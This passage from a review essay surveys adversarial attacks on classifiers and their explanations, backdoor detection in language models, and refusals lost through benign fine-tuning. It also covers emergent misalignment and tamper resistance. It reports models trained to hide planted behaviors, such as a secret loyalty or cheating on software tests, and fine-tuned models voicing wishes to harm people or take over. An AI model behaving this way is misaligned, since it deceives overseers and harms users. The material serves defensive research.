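Changing a yes to a no also alters an input much more than changing a pixel by a few brightness steps. The test assumes that the correct prediction stays the same, which is reasonable if a borrower lies about having savings but not if they really acquire some. Dishonest applicants would make only the changes that help them. In the example, these changes lower accuracy to 52%, and the bank could prevent them by asking for bank statements. Applicants can use a readable list to choose which answer to lie about, but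 the bank can use it to decide which few facts to check.

### Keeping many models and disclosing them

A model owner who has the whole Rashomon set can respond to an attack by switching to another tree, as long as it makes different predictions. The accuracies of two trees on the attacked data can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. If an attack reduces one tree's accuracy to 20%, a tree that disagrees with it on 5% of the attacked cases can reach at most 25%.

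Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree for each of six datasets and gave the altered data to the other trees. Trees that disagreed more with the best one on ordinary data tended to withstand the attack better. The correlation was positive for all six datasets and above 0.7 for four.

Switching trees protects the owner only until the attacker adapts, because nearly every tree failed when attacked on its own. In tests with up to ten trees, an alteration meant to fool several trees at once worked less well against each one as the number of targets grew.

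Disclosing many trees creates a privacy problem. Hsu and colleagues built Rashomon sets from the records of 100 people and gave DRAFT, a program designed to reconstruct training data, up to 200 of the trees. The reconstructions became more accurate as DRAFT received more trees, and trees chosen to differ from each other revealed more than trees similar to the best one. The sparsest tree alone revealed less than the densest, but a large group of the sparsest trees revealed more than a group of the densest, perhaps because the sparse trees differed more from each other.

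Hsu and colleagues recommend that owners keep the set private and publish one tree, which can avoid much of this conflict. For owners who want to release several trees, they suggest stopping when the reconstruction becomes too accurate or the gain in robustness levels off. With an illustrative privacy limit, this rule allows 2 trees for COMPAS and 12 for a diabetes dataset.

The risk to individuals depends on the size of the dataset. If $K$ of the $n$ training records change, raising the tolerance by $2K/n$ keeps every tree from the old Rashomon set in the new one. For one record in 50,000, the rise is 0.00004, so the set hardly depends on any one person. For one record in 100, it is 0.02, as large as the whole tolerance in the reconstruction experiment, so the theorem guarantees little for a clinic with 100 patients.

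### From trees to neural networks

Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a task, so Hsu and colleagues sampled them. They tested networks with two layers of 16 units on three small datasets. Choosing from a larger pool generally made it easier to find a network that withstood an attack on the original one. Disclosing more networks sometimes also made membership inference more successful.

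They also tested switching among ten image classifiers that identify named concepts, such as stripes, and use them to recognise an animal. Accuracy was 97.3% on unaltered images. A PGD attack on one classifier, with changes of up to 8/255, cut its accuracy to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images. Switching recovered about 18 of the 53 points lost. A stronger attack might do more damage, since ordinary image classifiers usually get almost everything wrong when attacked with changes of this size.

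All ten classifiers shared a large pretrained network, which would make them leak much the same information, so Hsu and colleagues did not measure privacy in this test. The experiments therefore support switching in larger networks but don't show whether disclosing several such networks causes the same privacy problem as disclosing many trees.

### Should an owner reveal the defence?

Interpretability is different from disclosure, since a model's owner can keep a readable decision tree secret or publish the weights of a network that nobody understands. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies a very limited disclosure, which is whether an image classifier has a defence against adversarial examples.

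The attacker can't see the target, so they practise on a substitute, which may be defended or ordinary. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 models. This table gives the target's average error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks:

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does best by matching the owner's choice. If the owner announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the owner keeps the choice secret, the owner's best strategy is to randomly use an ordinary model 21.53% of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

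Across the nine attacks and two image collections, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Differences this small might change with another selection of models.

This small disadvantage arises only if the owner announces which model is in use. An owner who announced only that they used an ordinary model 21.53% of the time would still have an expected error rate of 36.07%. Awad and colleagues found that robust substitutes worked better against ordinary targets too. If so, the attacker would gain nothing from the announcement. Their attacks made changes four times as large, which may explain the difference.

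Revealing how a defence works can cost much more, about 19 percentage points in Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON.

### Fooling a model and its explanation together

An explanation might help a doctor notice an attack, because an ordinary adversarial example often produces a strange heat map. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker can control the map as well. Their attack looks for an altered image $x$, within the usual limit on changes, that minimises

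$$\ell_{\text{prd}}(f(x),c)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}(g(x),m).$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the label $c$ that the attacker wants. The second is small when the explanation method $g$ produces the map $m$ that the attacker wants, such as the map for the original image. The parameter $\lambda$ balances the two aims.

Zhang and colleagues had full access to two ImageNet classifiers and four explanation methods. They altered images to get the label they wanted and succeeded in more than 95% of attempts, with explanation maps that looked very similar to the originals. They also attacked a prize-winning skin-cancer classifier and could see no difference between the maps for the original and altered images, so a doctor who trusted a diagnosis because the map highlighted the lesion would have had no sign that the image had been altered.

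Zhang and colleagues think the attack works because an explanation describes only part of what the classifier computes, so an attacker can manipulate the two separately. An attack aimed at one type of explanation method seldom fooled another type, so comparing explanations from several types might expose it, unless the attacker targets them all.

Other attacks change the explanation without changing the prediction. *SHLIME* (2025) describes early examples by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues. Such attacks used to require access to the model, which made them seem impractical, but *eXIAA* (2025) presents one that doesn't. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends them to models that link images with text. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) shares Zhang and colleagues' aim of changing the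 prediction while preserving the explanation, but applies it to data such as heart recordings.

A small decision tree avoids this problem. The questions that lead to a leaf are the whole calculation, so an attacker can't change the prediction without changing the explanation. A borrower who lies about having savings still gets the loan, but the bank can see that the decision depended on that answer.

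### Finding planted behavior

Defenders can also use a model's internal activity to look for backdoors, behaviors that an attacker has trained into the model and that appear only in response to a trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research on a scanner for models with public weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make a model repeat poisoned training examples that it memorized. It then ranks recurring strings by their effects on the model's outputs and on its attention, which determines how much each word influences the processing of others. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and none of 13 clean models.

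It is less suited to backdoors without a fixed trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) applied a released trigger scanner to 18 models in which a type of task, rather than a particular string, set off the planted behavior. The scanner brought out the behavior but found no trigger string, because none existed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about fictional worlds such as Harry Potter, and found that only one of 512 texts generated by the model was related to it.

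Another method hides words one at a time to measure how much each affects the answer. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that write by filling in blanks. Its detection rate was 99.3% with 5% false alarms, compared with 54.8% for the best existing defence. Further training with the triggers it found cut the backdoors' success rate from 95% to 1%. These results cover two kinds of attack, and an attacker who knew about the method might design a trigger to avoid it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoors planted during pretraining may use a model's normal circuits, so tools that look for unusual activity could miss them.

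Looking inside a model is useful only if it reveals more than questioning the model does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 56 language models that had planted behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and had learned not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its planted behavior.

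With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internal activity. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that examined or altered internal activity helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the results slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

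Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised successful investigations from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 by revealing features related to regulation, which prompted the investigator to ask about it. Two of the tools that relied only on questioning the model succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder found relevant features, related to programming problems, but the investigator still didn't work out that the model was cheating on software tests.

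*Pando* (2026) separates these effects by controlling whether a model's explanations are truthful, misleading or absent. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every method that examined its internals. Internal access helped only when the method isolated the features that determined the model's decision.

Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than flaws that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while other flaws may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help investigators find planted behaviors will also help them find natural flaws.

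## Flexibility and security: safety training lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune these models further for their own purposes. After a school fine-tunes a model on harmless examples to make it a better tutor, the model may give advice on bank robbery that it would previously have refused to give.

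### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the first clear measurement in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, making one pass through each collection. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share rated 5.

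| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | – | 0%, 18.8% |

Deliberately harmful training data raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo much more, to about 90%. A company can try to catch such data by screening customers' uploads, but this doesn't help with Alpaca or Dolly, which contain nothing that a filter for harmful content should remove.

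Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. It complied with up to 59% after fine-tuning that added a small set of new weights, and up to 84% after fine-tuning that adjusted all the weights.

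The type of data made a large difference. In the main experiment, which used the lighter method on seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions trained on it, Dolly in 18 and a collection of programming instructions in 15. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points. But the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B, so a customer can't assume that a narrow, factual dataset is safe. Versions of the same model trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed by up to 26 points, so each fine-tuned model needs its own safety test.

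### Why refusals are easy to lose

The usual explanation is that safety training changes little of the model. A language model learns about harmful subjects in pretraining, and safety training then teaches it to refuse certain requests. Later training can easily overwrite this small change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several versions of this explanation. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or it may involve only a small share of the weights. The model may also move back towards its pretrained behavior because pretraining used far more data.

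Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, provide some evidence for this. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost every harmful request gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. To find out why, they measured how sensitive the answers were to small changes in the weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer to question $i$, where the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal. The empirical Fisher matrix is

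$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top,$$

and its largest eigenvalues belong to the directions in which a small change to the weights most affects the answers. The single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Fine-tuning then made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive in part of the last layer, but science answers only 1.2 times. Refusals therefore seem to depend on a few directions that ordinary training can easily disturb.

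Fine-tuning can damage safety training even without the examples whose gradients push most directly against it. Guo and colleagues compared the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting ones and a random selection, and all three did similar damage. This counts against the rival explanation that a few unusual, conflicting examples cause the damage, because leaving them out should then protect the model. Those examples may still be harmful.

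"Overwritten" could also mean that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a possibility that Qi and colleagues raised. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained a probe on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

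The difference appeared slightly later. At the last token before the answer, the distance between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the others. The distance was smaller in models whose compliance had risen more. So the information that a request is harmful is still in the network, but it seems to have less influence on the answer. A probe can't prove this weaker influence, because it shows what the activations contain, not how the network uses them.

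If the distinction survives, refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues restored them with a few safety examples, and a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing any weights. But when Qi and colleagues added up to 1,000 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data, the harmfulness rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only from 31.8% to about 20%.

It is also unclear where in the network the problem starts. Guo and colleagues swapped activations between a model's original and fine-tuned versions and concluded that the final layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. But the final layer's activations contain the results of all the earlier layers, so this test would give the same result wherever the problem began. Among the models Cao and colleagues studied, those with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way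 through the layers.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that loses its refusals still does harm only when somebody asks for it, but fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior that nobody requested. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, the model began to express hostile views on unrelated subjects, such as a wish to harm people or take over the world. These views were not in the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

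Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences that don't invite a harmful ending, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed this sentence by saying it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code said it would use a gun to go after the person. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion weights.

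Smaller models can also become misaligned, because the training data matter as well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) produced misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35% in the four models it tested, using datasets by Chua and colleagues. Chua and colleagues had found that bad medical and security data have a stronger effect than insecure code. The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the same content led to about half as much misalignment when they presented it as code instead of advice.

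A popular explanation for why such narrow training has such broad effects is that the model takes on an evil persona. In support of this, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that the training strengthened internal features related to manipulation, sarcasm and role-play. Li and colleagues argue instead that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. They found that the closer a test prompt was to the training prompts in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern, which is evidence against a complete change of persona. The correlation overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the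 layer that worked best. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning help to predict which prompts will produce misaligned answers.

Developers may be able to avoid misalignment by stopping fine-tuning early. In five of the seven affected runs that Schreiber and Goldstein studied, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found none that clearly improved alignment at the same training loss. The two results are compatible because a model whose training is stopped early can do the task nearly as well as a fully trained one and still have a higher loss.

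Reversing the effect may be harder than it seems. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples appeared to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that improvement came from a difference in the length of the training answers.

Developers usually want a model to generalize broadly from a few narrow examples. Emergent misalignment is an unwanted case of such generalization, and testing the model only on the coding task would not reveal it.

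### One number, two meanings

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a task and measures its loss $L$ after each step. The number of steps needed to reach a target loss $\epsilon$ is

$$\tau=\min\{t : L(\theta_t)\le\epsilon\}.$$

A small $\tau$ means that the model needs little experience to learn a task, which raises its score on Chollet's measure of skill acquisition. This is good if the developer wants the model to learn the task. But if the task is to help with something dangerous, anyone with access to the weights can make the model do it with little further training. Researchers call a model tamper-resistant when $\tau$ is large for such tasks.

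Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that one number can have both meanings. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to make language models slow to learn it. One method removed medical documents from the pretraining data, and another removed individual medical words or parts of words. A third took the model pretrained on filtered documents and applied unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after pretraining. Their own method also filters documents, but during pretraining it regularly trains the model to predict medical text badly. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

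| Model size (weights) | Filtered documents | Filtered words | Filtered documents, then unlearning | Filtered documents, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the model about 20 times as resistant as filtering documents did. For a hospital that wanted to adapt the model for medical use, the same result would be a 20-fold loss of flexibility. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, so the protection is small in absolute terms.

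If the tester chooses poor training settings, the model learns slowly, which makes it look both less flexible and more secure than it is. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used the settings that reached the target fastest. Many developers of defences have been less careful. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but when other researchers test them, the best defences last only several hundred.

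Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, and searched for the most damaging settings for each kind of tampering. They counted only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model still reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the 10% limit, one Qwen3-8B model became very compliant, but its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, so its help might have been of little use. One defence, TAR, lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering.

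### Deep Ignorance

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out by removing documents related to the misuse of biology from the pretraining data. Their stronger filter removed about 8% to 9% of all documents. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered data, then tested their knowledge with exam-style questions on related but less dangerous biology.

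The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid the defences added later. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 can usually run more. They think collecting good training text may be a bigger obstacle.

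The 300 million tokens are not directly comparable with the 0.10 million that undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, because the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a much larger model could answer difficult questions after a fixed amount of training. A resistance figure means little unless the reader also knows the target, the training text and the method of retraining.

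In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the advantage of filtering may not be real. They retrained two of the Deep Ignorance models, then repeated the retraining after altering the weights in a way that took little compute and left every output the same.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions after 293 updates |
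|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, altered | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, altered | 225 | 42.7% |

The alteration removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions, and a similar one made the unfiltered model the slowest to learn of all. Much of the measured resistance can therefore depend on how the weights happen to represent the model, which an attacker can change. The result is weaker for new questions, where the altered filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one. The experiment used three runs per model and only 293 updates, so it can't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single step.

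Filtering seems to do little harm to ordinary ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The harm may be greater in subjects close to the filtered one. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, a much larger cut of 20% of the text, their largest model's loss rose by 0.44 on biology questions but by only 0.03 on general ones.

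A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers and put them to models with and without a summary that contained the answer. With the summary, the filtered models did well, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to learn from a text. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful subjects, made the models worse at using the summaries. No combination of defences held when someone both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text may not need the model's help to read it.

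Filtering also works less well against bad tendencies than against specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, which were trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can limit what a model is able to explain after it loses its refusals, but it won't stop the model from losing them.
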